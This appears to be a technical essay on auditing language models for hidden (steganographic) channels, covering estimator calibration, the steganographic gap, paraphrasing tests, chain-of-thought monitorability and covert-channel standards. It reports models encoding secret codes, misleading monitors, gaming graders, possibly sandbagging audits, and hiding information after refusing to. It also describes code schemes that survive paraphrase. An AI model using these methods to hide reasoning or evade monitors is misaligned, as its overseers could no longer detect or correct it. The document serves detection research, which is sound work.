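Song and Ermon applied these tests to InfoNCE, MINE, SMILE and a generative method based on a difference of entropies. One variable was an image and the other was a strip containing its top few rows. When the strip had no rows, the three critic-based methods gave zero, but the generative method did not. For the second test, they duplicated the image and added a shorter strip cut from the first strip, which adds no information. InfoNCE and SMILE passed, while MINE failed on handwritten digits and the generative method failed on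 colour photographs. For the third test, they used two unrelated images, each with its own strip. The generative method correctly doubled its estimate. The critic-based methods did so at most for very small strips, and with large ones they gave about the same value for two images as for one.

No method passed all three tests. The third failure could mislead an auditor who analyses outputs in groups. An estimator that has reached its ceiling gives the same number of bits for two outputs as for one, so the auditor would miss half of the leak.

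Lee and Rhee found a violation of the second rule in an image-recognition network. Their estimates were higher for the upper layers than for the lower ones, although the upper layers are computed from the lower ones and cannot contain more information. The estimators had evidently missed some of the information in the lower layers. An auditor can make the same comparison between texts before and after compression. If a lower bound on information rises after compression, the value for the original texts was too low.

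Passing all three tests is not enough, because an estimator that always returned half the true value would pass them too. Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi (2026), in *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion*, use a test on real text that also gives some idea of how large the estimates should be. They paired texts with machine-written summaries, then mismatched a growing share of the pairs. If a share ρ of the pairs is genuine, the mutual information is between ρ times its full value and 1 bit less than that, because the only added uncertainty is whether a given pair is genuine. By their calculation, English text as long as these summaries has an entropy of roughly 370 to 440 bits, so 1 bit hardly matters and the estimates should fall on a nearly straight line when plotted against ρ.

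The paper's own estimator, which works directly on tokens, came closest to this line. SMILE's estimates formed a roughly straight line but were far too low. Another estimator failed when fewer than half the pairs were genuine, and MINDE, which works well on images, gave no meaningful values.

With a small secret, the expected line is curved. If the output reveals a 1-bit secret half the time and is random otherwise, the true value is 0.19 bits, not 0.5. The auditor therefore has to calculate the curve before judging an estimator against it.

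Foresti and colleagues also tested their estimator on small amounts of information, using 100,000 DNA sequences labelled "human" or "worm". They randomised some of the labels and calculated a reference value from the accuracy of a classifier. The version that only had to predict the label matched the reference closely, while a version that also had to model the DNA did worse. This suggests that an auditor looking for a small secret in long texts should predict the secret from the text rather than model the text itself.

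### Calibrating an estimator for an audit

An auditor can adapt Lee and Rhee's noisy labels to the audited outputs without changing the outputs. The auditor picks a yes-or-no feature that is equally likely to be present or absent whatever the prompt, then gives each output an artificial secret that matches the feature except for random errors. With an error rate of 11%, the outputs carry 0.5 bits about this secret, and with a rate of 32%, about 0.1 bits. Any real hidden channel in the outputs does not affect these values, because the artificial secret depends only on the chosen feature and chance.

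A full calibration has five parts.

1. **A null channel.** The auditor assigns the artificial secrets purely at random and runs the whole procedure, including any search for good settings. The results show what the estimator reports when there is nothing to find, as the shuffled controls did for counting.

2. **Channels at several known rates.** These should range from well below to well above the rate that would matter. They should also take different forms, because an average of 0.1 bits per output could mean a faint signal in every output or a full bit in every tenth. In the tests by Foresti and colleagues, concentrating the information in some of the outcomes increased the estimators' bias.

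3. **A curve of estimated against true bits.** If the curve rises steadily but lies below the true values, the auditor can read the true rate back from it. Where the curve is flat, this is impossible, because many true rates give the same estimate.

4. **Growing sample sizes.** The auditor repeats the test with, say, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 outputs to see whether the estimates settle. An estimate can also settle at a ceiling, but with a planted channel the auditor can see that the value is wrong. The final calibration must use as many outputs as the audit itself. Abdelaleem and colleagues warn that many published tests supply fresh data at every training step, which hides overfitting.

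5. **Repeated runs.** Each run needs new artificial secrets, a new sample of outputs and a new random seed for training. In the discrete-diffusion paper by Foresti and colleagues, MINE's average over ten seeds was 10.21 where the true value was 10, which looks excellent. But the standard deviation was 6.33, so a single run could have been badly wrong.

The table below shows what the result might look like. *All its numbers are invented.* It assumes 100 runs at each rate, with 2,000 outputs per run. All rates are in bits per output.

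| True rate | Average estimate | Middle 90% of runs | Runs above 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.07 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.11 | 98% |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 to 0.20 | 100% |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.37 to 0.47 | 100% |
| 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 100% |

The alarm threshold comes from the first row. With no channel, only 5% of runs gave an estimate above 0.04 bits, so the auditor treats anything higher as a detection. The smallest detectable rate is the lowest planted rate that the estimator detects in nearly all runs, which here is 0.10 bits per output if we require at least 95%. This rate is higher than the threshold because a channel whose average estimate only just reaches the threshold is missed half the time, as the row for 0.05 bits shows.

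Suppose the audit of the real secret gives 0.03 bits. The auditor should report "below detection" and add that the test detects planted channels of 0.10 bits per output in 98% of runs. Reporting zero would be wrong because a channel of 0.05 bits could easily produce this estimate, and reporting 0.03 bits would be wrong because the estimator often gives that value when there is no channel.

The difference between zero and 0.10 bits per answer matters once the auditor multiplies by volume. Over a million answers a day, it adds up to 100,000 bits, enough to leak about 3,000 32-bit keys.

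An estimate of 0.16 bits is a clear detection, and the table helps correct it. Interpolating between the rows shows that 0.16 falls within the middle 90% of estimates for true rates from about 0.16 to 0.25 bits. An estimate of 0.05 bits also counts as a detection, but by the same method the true rate could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.10 bits.

The threshold allows a false alarm in 5% of audits of harmless models, or about 18 a year at one audit a day. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but increase the smallest detectable rate. More outputs per run can lower both. In a simplified model that Abdelaleem and colleagues analyse, the number of samples needed to detect a weak relationship is inversely proportional to the information it carries, so finding a channel half as large takes about twice as many outputs. More runs make the table more reliable but don't make the estimator more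 sensitive. With only 20 null runs, a single unusual result could determine the threshold.

A smallest detectable rate applies only to channels like the planted ones. If the first word of each answer carried the artificial secret, the 0.10-bit limit does not apply to a secret spread over hundreds of slight preferences in wording. The auditor should plant that kind of channel too and report its limit separately. None of these limits apply to encrypted messages.

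## Measuring a channel when no message is known

Planted messages, counting and neural estimates all need outputs whose hidden messages the auditor knows. In the hardest case, the auditor suspects that a model is passing on a hidden message, perhaps to another model or to a later stage of its own work, but doesn't know what it is. The upper bounds still hold, but they include harmless variety along with any message. The auditor can still observe how a text affects its readers. If it helps one reader much more than another of similar ability, it may contain something that only the first can read.

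### What a reader can use

Mutual information ignores how hard a text is to read. Suppose someone encrypts a page of English with a 128-bit key. A reader with unlimited computing power could try all 2¹²⁸ keys, and almost certainly only one would produce sensible English. In Shannon's terms, the encrypted page therefore reveals nearly everything about the original. But no real reader could finish the search, so the page is useless without the key. (The earlier example of one bit encrypted with one random key bit is different. Both keys give a plausible answer there, so unlimited computing power doesn't help.)

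In 2020, Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. It starts with a class of readers, V, such as all the ways of prompting a particular model. The readers assign probabilities to the possible answers to a question, first without the text Z and then with it. If A is the right answer and X is whatever the readers see in both cases, the usable information is

I_V(Z→A|X) = H_V(A|X) − H_V(A|X,Z),

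where H_V is the lowest average surprisal of the right answer that any reader in the class achieves. If the class contains every conceivable reader, this equals the ordinary mutual information I(A;Z|X). For realistic readers without the key, the encrypted page provides almost no usable information.

Processing a text can increase its usable information, even though it can never increase mutual information. Decrypting the page adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it lets everyone read it. The earlier argument that rewriting can only reduce what a receiver learns therefore doesn't apply to usable information, and a paraphrase may make a text more useful to some readers.

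Anwar and colleagues replace surprisal with whatever measure of success the auditor cares about, usually the share of questions answered correctly. They do this partly because probabilities from different models are hard to compare. Usable information is then the reader's accuracy with the text minus its accuracy without it.

### The steganographic gap

The auditor gives the same text and question to a suspected receiver and to a trusted outsider of comparable ability that doesn't know any code. When the text is a chain of thought, the suspected receiver is usually the model that wrote it, because a model's reasoning is in effect a message to itself. The steganographic gap is the difference between their gains:

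gap = receiver's gain − outsider's gain.

Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

normalised gap = 1 − (outsider's gain / receiver's gain).

Suppose both readers answer 40% of questions correctly without the text. With it, the receiver answers 90% correctly and the outsider 60%. Their gains are 50 and 20 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points. The normalised gap is 0.6, which means the outsider misses 60% of the benefit the receiver gets from the text.

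In their first test, Anwar and colleagues simulated a code that they could make stronger or weaker. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, general knowledge questions and puzzles about coin flips. The same model played both the receiver, which saw the original reasoning, and the outsider, which saw a version with a random share of the words in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. As this share rose from none to all, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. This shows that the measure responds as it should, although the receiver never had to decode anything.

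A second test used codes that models had learned. Anwar and colleagues trained one model to reason about coin flips with the codewords "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another to use "East" and "West" as well. A third model learned the task without codewords. When the model with four codewords was the receiver, its own reasoning raised its accuracy by 52 points. The same texts raised the accuracy of the model without codewords by only about 4 points, a normalised gap of 0.92, and that of the model with two codewords by 37 points, a gap of 0.29. When the model with two codewords was the receiver and the model without codewords was the outsider, the gap was 0.70. In the last two pairs, the outsider did not know two of the receiver's codewords, so counting unknown codewords would not have predicted the gap.

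The third test came closer to a real audit. Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it wrote programs with a backdoor, a flaw that one particular input activates. They asked each reader to name that input. The trained model's advantage over outsiders grew with the number of enciphered examples it had trained on. Outsiders based on GPT-4.1 did better than those based on the newer GPT-5, possibly because models from the same family share habits that help them read each other's codes.

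In the most instructive case, the gap was negative. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on each loan from the summary alone. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted, while the applicants' finances predicted the decision only 70% of the time. The researchers penalised any mention of nationality and rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants. The trained model reached about 90% accuracy, so its summaries evidently conveyed the applicants' nationality. But an untrained copy of the model could predict the decision from the summaries just as well, with both models correct 88% of the time. The summaries raised the accuracy of the untrained copy (the outsider) by about 22 points and that of the trained model (the receiver) by 11, so the normalised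 gap was −1.

Anwar and colleagues conclude that the summaries were not steganographic, because any capable model could pick up the tone. This follows from their definition, but it may not reassure an auditor, since a loan officer who reads one summary at a time could easily miss that the tone depends on nationality. The gap measures whether a code is private, so it can be zero even when there is an unnoticed channel that everyone can use. A code can also become private later. In the 2025 study that inspired this test, the model first used tone and then, after much more training, switched to a code that gave it an advantage over an untrained model.

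### Percentage points and their limits

The gap is measured in percentage points of accuracy, and there is no general way to convert it into bits. In the coin-flip test, the gap was about 48 points, but the answer carried at most 1 bit, whatever else the reasoning contained. A model could also hide a 32-bit key in its solution to a mathematics problem without helping anyone solve the problem. If the auditor tests only whether readers get the right solution, the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because one bit that changes a decision may matter more than a long message that doesn't.

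This method requires the auditor to choose a task that has known right answers and that the hidden information would help with. Anwar and colleagues show how much the result depends on this choice. They added remarks showing awareness of being tested to some of the reasoning, then enciphered the text, again with ROT13, which leaves digits unchanged. When readers had to solve the original problem, the gap stayed near zero because the numbers were still legible. When they had to say whether the reasoning contained such a remark, the gap rose sharply. The researchers suggest running many tasks, each based on a specific misuse that auditors fear. They also raise the possibility of tests that need no chosen task, such as asking readers to fill in missing parts of the text.

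Both gains should be the best that each reader could achieve, but in practice the auditor measures what each reader achieves with a few prompts. Underestimating the outsider makes the gap too large and can cause a false alarm. In one experiment, a model signalled nationality through capital letters in the headings of its loan summaries. An outsider predicted only 48% of decisions correctly, which left a gap of 52 points. The outsider had trained on summaries in a different style, and when the researchers asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style first, its accuracy rose to 65%, so about a third of the gap had come from the unfamiliar style. In the coin-flip task, making an outsider reason for longer also reduced the gap, because it worked out the codewords more often.

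A measurement can miss a real channel if it underestimates the receiver. In the loan experiment with positive and negative tone, Anwar and colleagues also asked both models to name the applicant's nationality, and the summaries didn't help either one. Yet both could predict the decision 88% of the time, and nationality determined the decision. Someone who knew that rule could have named the nationality just as often, so the information was available even though the models couldn't interpret it.

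A model could also underperform on purpose to keep the gap small. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than failing an ordinary test. A model that ignored its own reasoning would look suspicious, so it would have to do about as well as an outsider whose identity the auditor can keep secret. The auditor can also use several outsiders, which makes the deception harder but does not rule it out. The test also cannot detect information that the receiver will use only after the evaluation has ended.

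### Paraphrasing and retraining

Anthropic has used another test for hidden content in reasoning, which needs no outsider. It asks whether a model's reasoning is still useful after another model has reworded it. The simplest version would paraphrase each step before the model continues, but unfamiliar text can confuse a model even if it uses no code. In a preliminary trial, merely asking the model to put its thoughts in marked blocks reduced its accuracy on mathematics problems by 7%. Anthropic therefore trained new models on the reasoning:

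1. Collect reasoning that led to correct answers.
2. Have another model paraphrase it.
3. Take two copies of the base model, meaning the model as it was before it learned to reason, and train one on the original texts and the other on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the accuracy of the two copies on new problems.

If the reasoning relies on a code that the paraphrasing destroys, the second copy should do worse.

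In 2025, Anthropic applied this test to an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using 10,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had paraphrased. The two copies were almost equally accurate on 1,500 test answers. A control with no reasoning and another that only counted from 1 to 3,000 both did poorly, so the reasoning itself mattered, not just the extra computing time. The researcher who ran the test guessed that the paraphrasing had broken at least a fifth of any code based on wording or format. If so, hidden reasoning could account for at most about 7 percentage points of accuracy, five times the difference between the copies, while reasoning as a whole added more than 50.

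That estimate depends on how much of a code paraphrasing removes, which nobody knows in an actual audit. Anwar and colleagues, who report that Anthropic used the same method on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, measured it with codes they planted themselves. They trained models to signal nationality in loan summaries in six ways. Before paraphrasing, a receiver trained on the code predicted every decision correctly, while a reader without the code could predict about 70% correctly. They then tested a mild paraphrase, with instructions adapted from Anthropic's test, and an aggressive one meant to disrupt every possible code.

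| What carries the signal | Receiver's accuracy after mild paraphrase | After aggressive paraphrase | Gap before paraphrasing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | 100% | 61% | 52 |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% | 34 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 28 |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% | 27 |
| Invented risk categories | 100% | 95% | 48 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 28 |

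The mild paraphrase removed only one of the six codes. Even the aggressive paraphrase hardly affected the last two, which are encoded in the text's meaning and so survive any faithful paraphrase.

The aggressive paraphrase also damaged the summaries. A model compared them with the originals and flagged 16% as having lost or distorted important content, versus 3% after the mild paraphrase. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. Mistakes like this would make the second copy less accurate even if the reasoning contained no code.

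Either outcome of Anthropic's test is therefore ambiguous. If the copies do equally well, there may have been no code, or a code may have survived the paraphrasing and both copies learned it. There may also have been a code that neither copy could learn from the available examples. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphrasing may have removed a code, dropped ordinary reasoning steps or produced a style that is harder to learn.

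The steganographic gap, by contrast, was positive for all six codes. But Anwar and colleagues had taught the receivers these codes and chose a task that depended on the hidden information, which made detection much easier than it would be in an audit. They acknowledge that codes that emerge on their own may be less robust to paraphrasing than planted ones, and that mathematical reasoning probably leaves less room than loan summaries for hiding a signal in the meaning.

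### How much the reasoning reveals about the output

Both tests so far need questions with known answers. Another approach is to measure I(O;Z|X), the information that a model's reasoning, Z, gives about its final output, O, to someone who already knows the prompt, X. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity to study monitors, which are models that read another model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

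Suppose the monitor wants to know whether a program cheats on its tests, and let A be the answer. If A depends only on the prompt and the output, the information splits into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(A;Z|X) + I(O;Z|A,X).

The first part is the information the reasoning gives about cheating, and the second is the information it gives about the rest of the program. Neither can be negative, so if the total is zero, both are zero. The reasoning then gives no information about cheating beyond what is in the prompt, and no monitor can benefit from reading it.

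It is not sufficient, because all the information may be in the second part. Suppose the reasoning determines which of eight equally likely names a variable gets but has no bearing on whether the program cheats. The total is then 3 bits, but none of it helps the monitor detect cheating. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues also prove that reading the reasoning can raise the accuracy of the best possible monitor by at most √(2 I(A;Z|X)), with the information in nats. If the reasoning contains 0.02 nats about cheating, the improvement is at most 20 percentage points.

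To estimate I(O;Z|X), they have the model attempt each prompt 16 times. For each output o, they compare its probability given its own reasoning z with its average probability given all 16 pieces of reasoning:

log₂ [ p(o|z,x) / ( (1/16) Σₖ p(o|zₖ,x) ) ].

Like InfoNCE with a batch of 16, this estimate can't exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits per output. The researchers then divide it by the length of the output, so a 100-token output gets at most 0.04 bits per token, even if the reasoning determined every word. Comparing models whose outputs differ in length can therefore be misleading.

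A falling estimate can be a useful warning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics problems with a grader that accepted either the right answer or any negative number. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give a negative number. Both the estimate and the monitor's accuracy fell as it learned this, even though nothing in training rewarded the model for deceiving the monitor. When the researchers added such a reward, the monitor did even worse. With that reward, the estimate and the monitor's accuracy had an average correlation of 0.48 on the mathematics problems and 0.84 on a programming task, but only 0.08 on a third task, translating theorems into a formal language.

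A high estimate is harder to interpret. A model can raise the estimate by stating its answer in the reasoning, which makes the output predictable without explaining it. The researchers rewarded OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B for a high estimate, and in one condition told the model that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. With that hint, the model wrote the answer at least twice in 55% of its reasoning traces, compared with 4% without it. The estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064, a difference the researchers did not consider meaningful.

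Hidden reasoning can also raise the estimate, because the calculation uses the model's own probabilities, so a private code that the model can interpret counts as informative. In another experiment, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve simple equations while leading a monitor to predict the wrong answer. The model mostly learned to leave out steps, which lowered the estimate. The researchers then ran the training five more times with an added reward for a high estimate. In one run, the model stopped misleading the monitor. In three, it partly succeeded in misleading it, sometimes by including mistakes that it ignored in its final answer. In the fifth, where the monitor had instructions not to reject reasoning for missing steps, the model developed an extreme form of hidden reasoning. This run had by far the highest estimate, although the model's accuracy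 on the equations collapsed.

The researchers suggest calculating the estimate with another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's, since coded reasoning would do little to help that model predict the output. An auditor could calculate it both ways. If the reasoning provides 3 bits about the output under the model's own probabilities but 1 bit under the monitor's, the difference is a steganographic gap of 2 bits. This gap would need the same care as the gap in accuracy, because the monitor's figure may also be low only because it predicts the other model's style poorly.

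### A trait hidden in numbers

So far, the receiver has been a model that reads a text and answers a question, but text can also affect a model that trains on it. In Cloud and colleagues' 2025 subliminal learning experiments, a teacher model's trait reached a student model through lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* describes the filter used in this kind of experiment, which discards any answer containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators. Searching the remaining text for references to animals would therefore find nothing.

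One explanation in the literature is that a model's tokens are linked, so making one more likely also makes certain unrelated ones more likely. A teacher that favours "cat" would also slightly favour particular digits, and a student that learns to favour those digits would come to favour "cat". Another study found that the student doesn't pick up the teacher's preference if its training skips the digits on which teacher and student would make different predictions.

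If the links depend on a model's weights, a related student should be a better receiver than an unrelated one. The two 2026 studies mentioned earlier disagree about how much this matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* shows that even a related student picks up the trait only under certain conditions. The table gives the share of answers in which Qwen2.5-7B students mentioned a wolf after training on 10,000 lists of numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The system prompt is a short standing instruction, such as one telling the model that it is Qwen or ChatGPT. The paper gives a baseline of 8.9%.

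| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The student in the last row mentioned wolves almost every time with the ChatGPT prompt and almost never with the Qwen prompt. An auditor who tested it only with the Qwen prompt would have concluded that the numbers carried no hidden information. The columns also differ from each other when the prompts don't match, probably because the prompt affects how often a model mentions wolves. The auditor therefore needs a control student, trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher and tested with the same prompt.

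The result also depends on how the student trains. LoRA's rank setting determines how many weights it adds. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, but preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. Cloud and colleagues had used rank 8 for their open models and found the effect for only four animals. The effect faded when the rank was too low or too high, and it disappeared when training adjusted all of the student's weights. The paper concludes that subliminal learning is an unstable channel. This makes it a poor tool for a deliberate sender, but it also makes a single negative test weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

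Re-running the teacher would not reveal the channel either. The preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most likely digit, which left no random choices for a sampler to manipulate.

The idea behind the steganographic gap still applies, with students in place of readers. The auditor trains a suspected receiver and a comparable outsider on the suspect data, trains a control for each, and compares how much the data changed each student's behaviour. This requires at least four training runs for every combination of rank and prompt. The auditor must also guess which behaviour to test, since asking students about their favourite animal may not detect a preference for a particular tree or band.

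## Whether hidden capacity can be a routine audit metric

So far, researchers have mostly measured hidden channels in one-off experiments. To make hidden capacity a routine metric, auditors would have to measure every new model the same way and compare the result with a limit. In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense asked makers of secure computer systems for something similar.

### Limits in bits per second

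The department published its criteria for secure systems, known as the Orange Book, in 1983 and adopted them as a standard in 1985. The criteria sorted systems into classes, and the three highest (B2, B3 and A1) required an analysis of covert channels. The developer of a B2 system had to search for storage channels, where one program changes something stored in the machine and another detects the change, and determine the maximum bandwidth of each by measurement or an engineering estimate. B3 added timing channels, where the signal is a delay, and A1 required formal methods.

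*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the Orange Book, classifies rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and a system that can leak data that fast is hardly secure. It considers rates below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, since reducing them further can slow the whole system. It recommends that systems be able, if possible, to record the use of any channel faster than 1 bit in ten seconds.

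Some channels were easy to fix once developers had found them. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) gives the example of an operating system that numbers running programs consecutively. A receiver starts two programs and compares their numbers. The sender can signal a 1 by starting another program in between, which leaves a gap. This channel could carry 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems, but assigning the numbers at random made its capacity negligible with almost no effect on performance. To counter timing channels, one system randomised the clock that programs could see, which slowed the system by 5% to 6%.

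The limits were harder to defend. The Center acknowledged that the values of 0.1 and 1 bit per second were "not justified based on any specific policy", and argued that the right limit depends on what a system protects. Its guide compares two systems. The first processes 10,000 classified satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would leak one image in about 200 seconds, or less than 0.2% of the collection in an hour, which the Center considered negligible. The second generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second. The two acceptable rates differ by a factor of 5 million. The Center left the choice to the officials who approve a system for a particular use.

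The rules also required that a system be able to record the use of its storage channels, but they did not require anyone to record it. Even with full records, an auditor could not learn what had leaked, because the sender can encrypt it and the auditor cannot tell encrypted data from noise.

SC-31, a security control published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already sets a similar requirement for organisations to identify possible covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. However, CSF Tools' *SC-31*, which reproduces the control, lists it as not applicable in NIST's low, moderate and high baselines, the standard starting sets of controls for organisations. Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* lists optional additions, such as testing which channels someone could exploit and reducing their bandwidth to "organization-defined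 values", so NIST sets no limit of its own.

### When the message is short

A channel with a low rate can still leak a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang (1994) pointed out in *Covert Channels* that capacity describes the rate a channel can sustain over a very long time, so a channel with zero capacity can still deliver a message. In their example, the first bit takes one unit of time to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The average rate falls towards zero as the message grows, but the first four bits arrive without error after 15 units. If a unit is one second, 10 bits take 17 minutes, while a 32-bit key takes 136 years.

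Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It specifies how many bits may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. An operator might accept the loss of 10 bits over a week but not within a second. An auditor who tests with planted messages already has the data for this criterion: the length of each message, how many answers it took to send and how often the receiver got it right.

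They also worked out how much reducing a channel's capacity can slow ordinary use. In their example, a database accepts an update only if every user with a higher clearance agrees, so one of those users can leak a bit by agreeing or refusing. Random refusals by the others add noise. If 13 other users each refuse 10% of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to 0.15, according to their formulas. But an ordinary update then needs nearly five attempts on average when nobody is leaking anything. Rewriting a language model's answers involves a similar trade-off.

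### How many bits matter

One bit is enough to signal, for example, whether a model believes it is being tested. An encryption key may have 128 bits, and the weights of a one-terabyte model have 8 trillion. An auditor can set a limit per answer, as the Center did for its 64-bit keys, by dividing the size of the secret by the number of answers the service will produce while the secret matters. The table lists these limits for secrets that must stay safe for a year. The last column uses the 200,000-chip cluster that Cankaya and colleagues considered, which would produce about 86 billion 400-token answers a day.

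| Secret | 1,000 answers a day | 1 million a day | 86 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit signal | 3 × 10⁻⁶ bits per answer | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 128-bit key | 0.00035 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| One-terabyte model | 22 million | 22,000 | 0.25 |

At a million answers a day, a thief would need to hide 22,000 bits in each answer to steal the weights. A 400-token answer can carry at most about 6,900 bits, even if the sender picks freely from the whole vocabulary, so protecting the weights requires no limit on hidden capacity. On the large cluster, however, the same theft would take only a quarter of a bit per answer.

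The limits for keys are too low to check. The earlier invented calibration example could reliably detect channels of 0.10 bits per answer, which is nearly 300,000 times the limit for a 128-bit key at a million answers a day. Changing the key every day raises the limit only to 0.00013 bits per answer. No realistic sample can show that a model that has access to a key isn't leaking it, so an operator would do better to keep keys where the model can't access them.

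These limits are for a receiver who collects every answer, as someone with access to the service's outgoing traffic could. A customer who sees 100 answers a day can learn far less.

### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic publishes tests for hidden reasoning alongside its new models. The contents list of its February 2026 risk report, for example, includes Anthropic's steganography evaluations. The fullest account is in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview. Paraphrasing the model's reasoning did not reduce its accuracy on mathematics problems, and Anthropic concluded that in this domain the model does not use its reasoning text in ways people cannot read. (As the tests on loan summaries showed, a code can also survive paraphrasing.)

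Another test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model a secret side task to complete without a monitor noticing. In runs with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8%. Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic reports these results as accuracy and success rates, not in bits.

A model can do hidden computation even when its hidden capacity is zero, and no estimate of capacity would detect it. Claude models do slightly better on some problems when they first process a meaningless sequence such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning. A fixed sequence has zero entropy and can carry no message, but processing it gives the model extra computing steps. Anthropic believes that these steps allow only parallel computation, which is much weaker than ordinary reasoning.

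In the system card for the same model, Anthropic describes a test in which a model receives a password and must never reveal it, even in its reasoning. An automated investigator tried to extract the password in 50 conversations per model. Claude Opus 4.6 kept the secret best, but no model was very robust over long conversations.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling its reasoning text and completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but attributed the increase to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

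These documents do not show what is usual at other companies. According to the September card, Anthropic complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI through a general framework for assessing and reducing systemic risks. SC-31 does require a bandwidth estimate, but NIST wrote it for computer systems in general. For language models, the figures in bits come from research papers such as those by Roger and Greenblatt and by Rinberg and colleagues.

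### Would a routine figure help?

The best reason to measure every model is to detect changes between versions. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error let the software that assigns rewards see the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rewarding reasoning for how it looks could teach a model to hide things in it, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's August risk report also covers the exposure of reasoning to grading. A standard measurement of each version could have shown whether there was a change, but not its cause.

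Models' hidden reasoning abilities also change quickly, so *NEST* (2026) calls for continuous evaluation. It reports that models could not yet sustain hidden reasoning on complex mathematics, but that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 92% accuracy on a simple hidden counting task.

Audit results are comparable only if the tests use the same prompts, reference model, receiver and message length. A better reference model lowers the ceiling and a better receiver raises the demonstrated capacity, even when the outputs are identical. When a better receiver appears, auditors can run it on stored answers from older tests, as long as they also kept the planted messages. A better way of prompting the sender is harder to apply to past tests because it requires access to the old models.

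Figures in bits are also easier to refute than a verbal rating such as "low". If an auditor reports a ceiling of 160 bits per answer and someone gets 200 bits per answer through under the same conditions, the ceiling was wrong. Failing to reproduce a demonstrated figure does not refute it, because the second team may simply have been less skilled. The original team can settle the matter by publishing the messages, the answers and the receiver's method.

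A loose ceiling on hidden capacity can still be useful when the secret is large, contrary to a common objection. Even if the ceiling is ten times too high, it rules out the theft of a large model through a small service. It usually can't rule out the theft of a key, because a key is so small that even the exact capacity would be enough to leak it.

The demonstrated figure has the opposite weakness, since it depends on how hard the auditor tried. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not fine-tune its models for most of its tests of covert abilities, and worries that training a model directly against a monitor would make it unrealistically good at evading that monitor. It also notes that its tests may be too hard in one respect, because the prompt contains the secret task and a model may be more likely to mention something in its prompt than a goal that exists only in its weights. Tests that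 plant a message in the prompt could underestimate capacity for the same reason. The auditor can partly address this by reporting the effort spent on each test and giving every model the same amount, but the figure remains a lower bound.

Companies might also start to optimise the metric. The ceiling is fairly hard to manipulate, because a model with more predictable outputs has less room to hide information in them, provided that the reference is valid and the sender cannot switch to an unmeasured channel. The demonstrated figure is much easier to manipulate. A company could train its model to refuse planted messages, and the figure would fall to zero even if the model could still hide messages of its own. *NEST* found that in under 1% of cases, GPT-5.2 refused an instruction to hide information but hid it anyway. The receiver should therefore also check refusals for hidden messages.

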